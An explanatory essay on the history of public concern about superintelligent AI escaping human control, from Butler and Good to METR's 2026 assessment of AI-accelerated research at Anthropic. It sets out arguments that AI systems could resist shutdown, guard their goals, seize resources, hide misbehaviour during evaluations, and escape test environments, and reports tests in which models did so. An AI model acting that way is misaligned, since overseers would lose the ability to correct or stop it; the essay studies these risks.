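# Public concern about superintelligent machines beyond human control, 2000 to 2026

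## What the worry is and what came before 2000

Some researchers, company heads, politicians and ordinary citizens fear that people will one day build a machine far cleverer than themselves and then lose control of it. When the computer scientist Bill Joy expressed a version of this fear in a magazine essay in 2000, it was mostly confined to science fiction and a few small research circles. Over the next 25 years it reached front pages, opinion polls and heads of government, and in September 2026 the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown.

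Why the concern spread is a separate question from whether the danger is real. The level of public alarm is poor evidence either way, because a sound argument can go unread in a technical book for decades, while a bad one can get wide newspaper coverage within a week.

### The terms

Superintelligence means a machine that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task, including mathematics and negotiation. A program that can only play chess or prove theorems does not qualify, even if it does so better than any human.

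Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and most writers treat it as the step before superintelligence. An example would be a single system that could keep a firm's accounts and then learn to draft its contracts, about as well as a competent employee. Researchers have not agreed how to tell when such a system exists. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, requires a system to match a well-educated adult in both its range of mental skills and its ability at each. The paper scores progress from 0 to 100 per cent, using tests that psychologists use on people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that standard on the grounds that human cognition is not really general, and proposes judging systems by how fast they adapt to new tasks. Because definitions differ,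 an executive who promises AGI in three years and another who promises it in ten may be forecasting different things.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks over many steps without constant human supervision. If a company tells an agent to reduce customer complaints and it deletes the complaints form, it has followed the instruction without doing what the company intended.

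Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system that acts against their wishes. For instance, a company's engineers might order an AI agent to stop and find that it has copied itself to computers they cannot reach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives a strict definition, in which one or more systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes and adopts this definition.

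Other people use the phrase far more loosely. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes an AI policy practitioner who called it "poorly defined to date", and notes that a chatbot getting round one of its own guardrails technically counts. The same paper describes a scale from the research group Apollo Research, which runs from "deviation", where the harm stays below national level, through a "bounded" loss that is hard but possible to contain, to a "strict" loss that is permanent. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) reports that the Chinese-language literature has no established definition. A headline about AI "out of control" can therefore refer to almost anything on that scale.

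An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. An asteroid large enough to kill everyone would count, and so would a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, even if billions of people were still alive. A terrible war would not count if the world recovered from it.

These things can occur separately. The agent that deletes the complaints form is misaligned, but if someone can switch it off, it is only a nuisance. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* points out that even a permanent loss of control need not end in extinction, since the outcomes would vary in severity. The fear in its full form requires all four of these: someone builds a superintelligence, its aims differ from those of its makers, nobody can stop it, and the damage is permanent.

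### Three worries that are not this one

News reports often mix this fear with worries about jobs, bias and misuse. When a firm replaces forty clerks with software, the clerks are worse off, but the firm still controls the software. A recruitment program that marks down women's applications is faulty, usually because it was trained on records of past hiring, but the employer can withdraw it. A fraudster who clones a voice to rob a pensioner has full control of the tool. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts loss of control under "malfunctions", effects on the labour market under "systemic risks" and malicious use under a separate heading.

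Worries about losing control of AI overlap with other worries about it. For example, a criminal could release an agent that nobody, including the criminal, could recall. But much of the mixing comes from the way people present the subject. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and BBC News published a summary of the dangers that the organisers, the Center for AI Safety, had in mind. *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023) reproduces the summary, which lists chemical weapons made with the help of drug-discovery tools, misinformation, power concentrated in fewer and fewer hands, and people growing dependent on machines. The first three are things that people do with AI. Dependence is closer to loss of control, but it doesn't involve a superintelligence escaping its makers, so a reader frightened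 by the list was not necessarily frightened of superintelligence.

### Four early sources

The oldest text that writers on the subject usually cite reads at least partly as a joke. On 13 June 1863 The Press, a local newspaper in the colonial settlement of Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, an Englishman in his twenties who had recently read Darwin's *Origin of Species*. Butler, who had in mind machines such as steam engines and watches, described them as a new kingdom of life in which usefulness to people takes the place of natural selection. He wrote that people were giving machines more power to regulate themselves every day, and "in the course of ages" would find themselves the inferior race. Humans would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. Butler thought they would probably live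 quite well, since the machines would need people to feed, repair and reproduce them. But he then demanded "war to the death" against every machine of every sort, and argued that any objection that this was impossible proved that human servitude had already begun. Butler added the idea of machines as humanity's successors, and the suspicion that people might grow too dependent on them to turn back.

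In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing took up Butler's idea but imagined a faster takeover. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) supposed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so it would not take them long to "outstrip our feeble powers". He said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, and he compared this to Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), though the machines in the novel never actually take control. Turing did not think the takeover would start soon. In another radio talk that year, he placed the danger within the next thousand years and called it "remote but not astronomically remote".

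Turing gave the "take control" talk on The '51 Society, a discussion programme from the BBC's Manchester studio, and it was published only after his death. More is known about the audience for the other talk, "Can Digital Computers Think?", which was broadcast on 15 May 1951 on the Third Programme, the BBC's highbrow service. In *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, Jones (2004) estimates that the Third Programme typically had around 90,000 listeners and about 1 per cent of BBC radio listening. Jones could find only one review of the talk, by Martin Armstrong, who disliked the idea of a thinking machine, "not, however, because it frightens me", but because he thought the term a misuse of words.

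The mechanism came from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes during the Second World War. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas (Muehlhauser, 2012), quotes a 1959 paper in which Good wrote that a capable enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing with such machines was "to give them the aim of serving human beings", which is now called alignment. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) sketched a route that began with building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times more would produce the equivalent of a baby, and a small percentage on top of that would produce the equivalent of the baby Newton. People would then teach the machine its own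 construction and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. Good foresaw unemployment as a side effect, wanted a single such machine under the United Nations, and guessed that it would all happen in 1978.

Later writers mostly quote the 1965 version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, in which Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. People would then never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote the passage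 tend to drop this condition. They also drop the paper's first sentence, in which Good wrote that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

The paper grew out of talks to specialists at a conference on "biocommunications" in Los Angeles in 1962 and an engineers' meeting in January 1963, according to a note reprinted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. It appeared in a technical series called *Advances in Computers* and attracted little attention for years, according to You On AI's online guide *I. J. Good*. In 1970 Good called for an association to study the question and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. Much later he changed his mind about the need for hurry. In a 1998 biographical note for an award, he wrote that "survival" in the paper's first sentence should probably read "extinction", because international competition would keep anyone from stopping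 the machines. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat came across it after Good's death among papers that Good's assistant had kept.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, used "Singularity" for the moment when greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive progress. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also drew grim conclusions that Good had not drawn in 1965, including that humans might go extinct. He argued that such a machine would be no more a tool of humans than humans are tools of rabbits. He thought confinement would fail because a machine that thought a million times faster than the people confining it would eventually give them "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. He expected laws to fail too, because every advance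 in automation is so valuable that a country that banned it would only hand it to a rival.

Vinge acknowledged that perhaps none of this would happen. Some researchers thought that single neurons did far more computing than most people believed. If they were right, a brain had up to ten billion times the computing power of the machines of the day. Vinge also repeated the writer Charles Platt's jibe that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Good's guess of 1978 supports Platt's criticism.

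The essay began as a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored with an aerospace institute in Ohio, and a version appeared in the magazine *Whole Earth Review*. Vinge had presented the idea to a larger public ten years earlier, in an opinion column in the magazine *Omni*. His list of writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, calls the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In the 1990s the people who argued about the idea at length were mostly on the extropians mailing list, an email group that began in 1991. Muehlhauser credits the list with hundreds of discussions and many of the ideas that later reached books. Vinge wrote that as the Singularity came closer, it would loom larger over human affairs "till the notion becomes a commonplace".

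### What the cinema had already supplied

Millions of people who had never heard of Good knew HAL and Skynet from films. HAL, the ship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills members of the crew when they plan to disconnect it. Good advised Kubrick on the film. Skynet, in *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels, is a military computer network that turns against humanity, starts a nuclear war and hunts the survivors with robots.

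Both drew on older stories. Muehlhauser lists several: Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), in which robots kill every human but one; D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), in which one of two superpower computers takes over the planet; and Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947). Williamson's machines are ordered to serve people and guard them from harm, and they obey so thoroughly that they lobotomise anyone who resists. Of these stories, it is the closest to the alignment problem, though it is much less famous than Skynet. Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* also features a long-past crusade against thinking machines called the Butlerian Jihad, a name Sci Phi Journal traces to Butler.

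So the public already had a picture of machines that refuse to be switched off, and it included malice and armed robots. This helped people who later tried to raise the subject seriously, because the idea was easy to grasp, but it also made the idea easy to laugh at. Good had felt this difficulty as early as 1965, when he wrote that his remarks were "worthy of emphasis outside of science fiction". Nerlich records that when Cambridge academics set up a centre for the study of existential risk in 2012, some tabloids called it the centre for "Terminator studies".

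### What "public concern" can mean

People who write that concern about AI has risen may mean any of four things. One is that more articles or broadcasts mention the subject. In June 2023, Nerlich searched a news database for items that contained both "existential risk" and either "AI" or "artificial intelligence". The search found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, with a clear rise from around 2017. About 200 of them were in British newspapers.

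A count of that kind cannot show how alarmed, hopeful or mocking the articles are, because it gives a hopeful article the same weight as a warning of extinction. The earliest British item in Nerlich's search, from 2007, was headlined "We will have the power of the gods…" and previewed a television series whose presenter looked forward to an age of "scientific mastery".

Poll answers can differ from both how much people read about the subject and how often they think about it. Someone may read ten alarming articles and remain unconcerned, or may answer "very concerned" when an interviewer raises the subject and not think of it again for a year.

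The last category is what politicians and institutions do, which includes passing laws, holding summits, publishing official reports and funding research. California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both cover loss of control and require developers to assess the threat. A few well-placed specialists and officials can bring about rules like these while most voters are focused on other issues.

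Any of the four can change without the others. In the 1980s *The Terminator* filled cinemas, but no legislature passed a law about superintelligence. Coverage can double because a government has announced a summit, and still be calmer in tone than before. Nerlich writes that talk of existential risk "explodes" in 2023, which fairly describes the volume of British coverage. A news database cannot show whether British readers were more afraid by the end of the year.

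## The technical argument, step by step

Good supplied the intelligence explosion and Vinge added the bleak conclusions, but neither broke the argument into steps that a critic could reject one at a time. Later writers did. A common version runs like this:

1. People can build a superintelligence.
2. It may arrive fast, through recursive self-improvement.
3. High intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
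4. Agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources (instrumental convergence).
5. It is hard to give a machine exactly the goal one intends, and hard to check which goal it has.
6. Therefore people may lose control of it.

### The premises

The usual argument that superintelligent machines are feasible starts from the limits of the brain. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, notes that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer's clock can run at two billion cycles a second. A brain also has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, while a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. The physical limits on machine intelligence are therefore well above the human level. It doesn't follow that anyone knows how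 to build such a machine, since faster hardware doesn't fix a bad program. But people have already built machines that exceed them at single tasks such as arithmetic and chess, and the premise extends this to nearly all tasks.

One sign of how fast AI is improving is the length of the programming jobs it can finish. The newsletter Understanding AI measures these jobs by how long a human programmer would need. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, managed jobs of about 30 seconds. Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, managed jobs of about 12 hours, or 1,440 times as long. By November 2026 METR, an independent group that measures what AI models can do, put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks. Human researchers did most of the work behind that rise, so the figures don't show that AI caused it. The premise also requires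 that AI will come to do the improving.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave this claim a formula in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought the argument to a general readership:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain requires. If the system does all the work of improving itself, optimisation power is proportional to the system's ability, A, and equals cA, where c is a constant.

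If recalcitrance is a constant k, the rate of improvement is (c/k)A. The system improves faster in proportion to its ability, so growth is exponential: A(t) = A₀e^((c/k)t), where A₀ is the initial ability. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to ability and equals kA, the A's cancel and the rate is a constant c/k. Growth is then linear: A(t) = A₀ + (c/k)t.

These cases lead to very different results. Suppose a system starts with an ability of 1, and c/k is set so that its ability would double in the first year if recalcitrance stayed constant. After ten years of constant recalcitrance, its ability is about 1,000. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to ability, the system starts at the same rate but reaches only about 8. If recalcitrance rises with the square of ability, it reaches less than 4. A self-improving machine can therefore advance explosively or slowly, depending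 on a quantity that nobody can measure in advance, so the formula clarifies the dispute about speed but can't settle it.

The orthogonality thesis holds that great intelligence need not bring good aims with it, so a sudden superintelligence would not necessarily be welcome. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) stated that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with more or less any final goal. One of his examples is a machine whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, all of which such a machine could have. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess, which will not start to see that it ought to win just because it gets cleverer.

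This definition also lets Bostrom avoid an objection from moral philosophy. Some philosophers think there are moral facts, and that any fully rational being would grasp and act on them. Bostrom replies that even if they are right, a machine could lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral facts and still plan better than any human.

It is easy to read too much into the thesis, which is about what is possible, not how likely it is. Bostrom says in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence any particular goal would be easy in practice. Carlsmith adds a point he first heard from the philosopher David Chalmers, that intelligence and certain goals might still be strongly correlated in the machines people actually build. The thesis therefore undermines the hope that a more intelligent machine is bound to be kinder, but it is not by itself a reason to expect a bad one.

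Instrumental convergence is meant to supply that reason. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro put it forward in *The basic AI drives* (2008), which he opened by disputing the idea that harmless goals make a system harmless. He argued that sufficiently advanced systems would have "drives" to protect their goals from alteration, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources, unless their designers took care to prevent it. Bostrom's later list has five items: preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring resources.

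A machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi has no fear of death, but it will calculate more digits if it is still running next year, if nobody has rewritten its goal, and if it has more computers. People are an obstacle to all three, because they could switch it off or change its goal, and they use electricity it could run on. A modest goal doesn't obviously solve this. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to count them again and again, since each check makes it very slightly more certain that it has succeeded.

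Bostrom attached conditions that narrow the thesis considerably. The paperclip machine keeps checking only if it doesn't have to give up something it values more. An agent with primitive technology, or with rivals as strong as itself, may gain too little from seizing resources to justify the effort. The thesis applies fully to an agent that is already far more powerful than anyone around it.

All of this would be harmless if engineers could reliably build a machine whose goals matched their own. In Carlsmith's example of why they might fail, trainers penalise a system whenever they catch it lying. They hope to teach it not to lie, but the same penalties could instead teach it to avoid only the lies that would be detected. Both rules produce the same behaviour whenever the trainers can check the answer.

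Loss of control is the last step in this argument. Bostrom's pi machine might cooperate with people for years, because cooperating yields the most digits. If it expected more digits from destroying humanity, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn". Carlsmith contrasts this with ordinary technological failures. A power-seeking machine would work against the people trying to stop it, whereas nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

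Many writers support the conclusion by analogy with chimpanzees, whose fate depends on humans because humans are cleverer. Carlsmith, who takes the danger seriously, finds the analogy suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are cleverer than mice, yet the fate of mice has never depended on chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people have a great deal of say in how they build AI.

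### From written goals to trained ones

Omohundro and Bostrom wrote when it was natural to imagine a programmer typing in a goal. The danger, as in old stories about wishes, was that the machine would do exactly what the programmer wrote, and the programmer would have left something out. Developers now train AI systems instead. They take a network containing billions of adjustable numbers, feed it vast amounts of data, much of it human writing, and change the numbers little by little until the outputs score well. Whatever the system ends up aiming at, if it aims at anything, is a by-product of this training. Carlsmith describes the result as a system that performs well by some measurable standard but whose objectives nobody directly controls or understands.

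A model that has read most of the internet can usually tell what a person means by a loosely worded request, so a machine that follows instructions too literally has become less plausible. Bostrom placed machines that care only about counting sand or making paperclips in the space of all possible minds, but they look less likely to result from training on human writing. The argument is stronger in another respect, because nobody can read a model's goal from billions of numbers, whereas a programmer could at least check a written goal for gaps. The worry has moved from whether people can say what they want to whether training has produced a system that shares their goals, since a system can understand those goals without sharing them.

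Some researchers have complained that the case for alarm shifted as its older versions ran into trouble. Carlsmith partly accepts this, but holds that the basic argument is still that advanced agents would be powerful and, with the wrong objectives, could have reasons to disempower people. His own version drops several older parts, including the assumption that an AI system maximises a single mathematical quantity and the reliance on recursive self-improvement. He thinks that slow progress spread over many companies could still end in disaster, so a reader who rejects the second premise on the list above still has to address the others.

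### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith also assigned a probability to each step, which was unusual in this literature. He considered systems that make and carry out plans, understand how gaining power would affect those plans, and outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. He estimated how likely such systems were to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each probability in the table assumes that everything above it has happened.

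| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until practically all of humanity has lost power permanently | 40% | 5.4% |
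| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith had most doubt about two claims, giving each a probability of only 40 per cent. The first was that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones. He expected ordinary testing to expose many faults and companies to have good reasons not to release a machine they couldn't trust. The second was that a trillion dollars of damage would grow into the defeat of humanity. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and people might well organise an effective response after a shock of that size.

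Carlsmith's total is the product of the probabilities of six steps, so changing any one of them changes the total in the same proportion. A reader who thinks safe systems are very likely to be harder to build, and raises that step from 40 per cent to 80, gets a total of 10.3 per cent, while lowering it to 10 per cent gives 1.3. Someone might conclude from progress since 2021 that the first two steps are now certain, but if the other four stay the same, the total rises only to 9.9 per cent. News that AI has become more capable can therefore at most double Carlsmith's figure, unless it also changes the reader's view of alignment, corporate caution or the ability to recover from accidents.

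In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10 per cent. He had never treated the original estimate as firm. When he put low and high values into every step, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and his own best guess moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. He also knew that long chains can mislead, because people hesitate to assign very high probabilities and so adding steps tends to lower the total. As a check he rebuilt the argument with three steps, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. But he had tried to keep the two sets of figures consistent, so the match is weak confirmation. He also warned that the people he discussed these questions with most were "heavily" selected for being worried about them, as he was himself.

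*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's steps and makes explicit the condition that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Without that knowledge, a system could hardly behave well during tests and differently afterwards.

### Objections about drives

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the best-known objection in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 essay for Scientific American. They argued that the urge to dominate belongs to animals that evolved in competition with each other. Machines have no such history, so they will not want to take over unless someone builds in that desire.

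This is a reasonable account of human ambition, but it misses Bostrom's claim. He had already complained that Omohundro's word "drive" suggests an inner urge of the kind that people feel and sometimes resist. He used the comparison of filling in a tax return instead. Nobody has a drive to do it, but most people do it because not doing it would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. The pi machine would guard its off switch for the same reason.

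LeCun also responded to this argument in a 2019 online debate with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He argued that engineers would build safeguards into a machine's objectives and correct them when they fell short, as they do with other technology. Both sides can accept that a badly designed agent would resist being switched off. They disagree about whether engineers will notice a bad design in time, which again raises the problem of checking a machine's goals.

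*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems at Utrecht University, objects that Omohundro's paper treats existing AI as "goal seeking systems" for which the end always justifies the means. The objection has some force against careless retellings of the paper. A chess program does not try to take over computers, for example, because it plans only moves on the board. But Omohundro wrote that the tendencies would be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so he allowed that they could be counteracted. How far the argument applies to a system depends on whether it plans over long periods and in the real world, which AI agents do more than chess programs.

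### Can AI speed up its own development?

The other long-running objection concerns recursive self-improvement. Carlsmith points out that feedback loops can peter out, and that anyone who predicts an explosion needs to explain why this one won't. Improving an AI system takes experiments as well as ideas, experiments take computing power, and the factories that make the chips cost billions of dollars. Faster programming may also not speed up the rest of a researcher's job. If half of a researcher's time goes on tasks other than writing code, and code can't replace those tasks, then even instant programming can at most double the researcher's output, according to a calculation in a discussion of a 2026 post by Thomas Kwa on the forum LessWrong.

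Both sides had to argue about this in the abstract until November 2026, when they got some measurements from METR. METR staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October, examining internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

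The uncertainties are large. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and that the figure drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also can't check the reasoning in full. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help competitors. The summary line of the AP's report (2026) says simply that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

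Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimated what doubling the pace of AI progress would require in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). AI models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they must speed up by more than overall progress does, perhaps to two to three times their current rate. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these count equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold increase takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raised the estimate to around ten times because the easy discoveries are made first.

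On these figures, ten times the labour produces only twice the progress. In Bostrom's terms that is considerable resistance, and on its own it would be evidence against an explosion. But the supply of AI labour grows with each better model, and Cotra thinks the gains could compound quickly. She describes superintelligence within a year as the "naive extrapolation". Her estimate fits informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put their own speed-up at about twelve times. Those reports are weak support, though. In May METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, partly because METR's own research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

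Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found the results grim but unsurprising, and reported that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the part a sceptic would most want to read.

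The findings had consequences under Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

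Google DeepMind had reached a different result a month earlier. According to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the company reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. When one new model scored above the trend, the company attributed this to more computing power and investment.

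The reports are compatible because they cover different companies and use different measures. DeepMind's experience is what one would expect if programming were only part of the job. But the company was assessing itself, and in late November one of its leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. METR's assessment has made it hard to defend the claim that AI cannot noticeably speed up AI research. It remains unclear whether this speed-up will lead to further speed-ups, as the argument's second premise requires.

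### Bottlenecks outside the laboratory

A newer line of criticism accepts much of this but disputes the conclusion. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected treating it as something like a separate species. They cited Bostrom as a source of the view they opposed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will set the pace of AI's effects on society. AI may find new drugs in a week, for example, but clinical trials still take years.

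They also take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results a computer can check and open-ended work. In one of their experiments, AI agents wrote research papers, which expert reviewers rejected. METR's main finding at Anthropic concerns well-specified tasks, so it is compatible with this view. Later in November, METR reported that models were also improving on hard-to-score tasks, which suggests the gap is at least not a fixed barrier.

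Slow adoption is a stronger objection to forecasts of overnight prosperity than to the fear of losing control. An AI company can use its own models in its own research on the day it finishes them, without waiting for hospitals or courts to adapt. A power-seeking system would also not need society to adopt it willingly. It would still face physical obstacles, many of which Carlsmith lists. It would need computers, money, cooperative people or automated factories, and time for experiments that can't be hurried. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want a broad range of defences, including alignment, and regard society's ability to absorb shocks as the most neglected. Someone who accepted Carlsmith's reasoning could agree, because better defences would lower his estimate of the chance that a trillion-dollar accident escalates into the end of human control.

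### Tests of how models behave

Carlsmith predicted in 2021 that if alignment was a real problem, people would probably see "warning shots" first, in which weak systems lied, broke out of test environments or acquired resources without permission, clumsily enough for someone to notice. By 2026 developers and government institutes were routinely testing for such behaviour and had found some, usually in artificial settings built to provoke it. After AI agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face that year, the question was no longer confined to the laboratory, though Cotra considered METR's assessment much bigger news about the risk.

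These tests support one limited part of the argument, that training sometimes produces systems that do things their makers did not want. They give little evidence of lasting goals that a system pursues across many situations, which the pi machine has by definition. The results also do not get steadily worse with each new model. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 went outside the limits of a deliberately weakened test environment far less often than an earlier Mythos model.

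An optimist would read that as engineers noticing a fault and correcting it, as LeCun said they would. But Carlsmith had warned about such results. A more capable system is better at working out which behaviour people are looking for, so bad behaviour in tests could become rarer even if the underlying problem remained. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested. When the UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version, the model considered in nearly every case that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

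## Bill Joy's essay of 2000 and the decade after it

In April 2000 the American magazine Wired ran a cover story by the software engineer Bill Joy, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which argued that new technologies could make humans an endangered species. Good had written for specialists, and Vinge was a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, but Joy came from the top of the computer industry. According to Dixon (2000) in *Manifest Technology*, he had led the design of Berkeley Unix, an operating system that became a standard in universities, and co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems in 1982. By 2000 he was Sun's chief scientist, and Fortune magazine had called him "The Edison of the Internet".

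Joy traced his alarm to a chance meeting with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, after both had spoken at a conference. Kurzweil gave him part of the manuscript of his next book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In it, Kurzweil predicted that a personal computer would match the processing power of a human brain around 2020, and he looked forward to people merging with their machines. Joy accepted the trend but feared where it led. He expected that by 2030 people could build computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which is roughly the increase if power doubles every eighteen months for thirty years.

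The manuscript also quoted a passage that troubled Joy before he knew who had written it. Its author imagined computer scientists building machines that do everything better than people. People would come to rely on the machines for decisions too complex for humans to make, until switching them off would amount to suicide, even though people had not deliberately handed over power and the machines had not seized it. If a small elite kept control of the machines instead, it would no longer need everyone else's labour, and might exterminate them or keep them like pets. Joy turned the page and found that the author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured Joy's friend, the computer scientist David Gelernter. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but that his argument needed an answer.

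The loss of control in Kaczynski's passage is closer to the dependence Butler feared than to Bostrom's scenario, in which a machine turns on people to protect its goal. Joy spent much of the essay on other dangers.

### What Joy was afraid of

Joy warned about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He feared that a terrorist or a careless laboratory could use genetic engineering to make a plague that killed selectively, as in Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*. Nanotechnology means building things atom by atom, and Joy thought its crucial invention, a molecular "assembler", was likely within twenty years. Assemblers that copied themselves without limit could smother all other life, an outcome called "grey goo". He also feared that an intelligent robot would be only a small step from a robot species that made improved copies of itself.

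Self-replication linked the three technologies. Unlike a nuclear bomb, which explodes once, an engineered germ or an assembler could multiply by itself. Building a bomb also takes rare materials and large facilities, while anyone with the right knowledge could make the first germ or assembler. Joy called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

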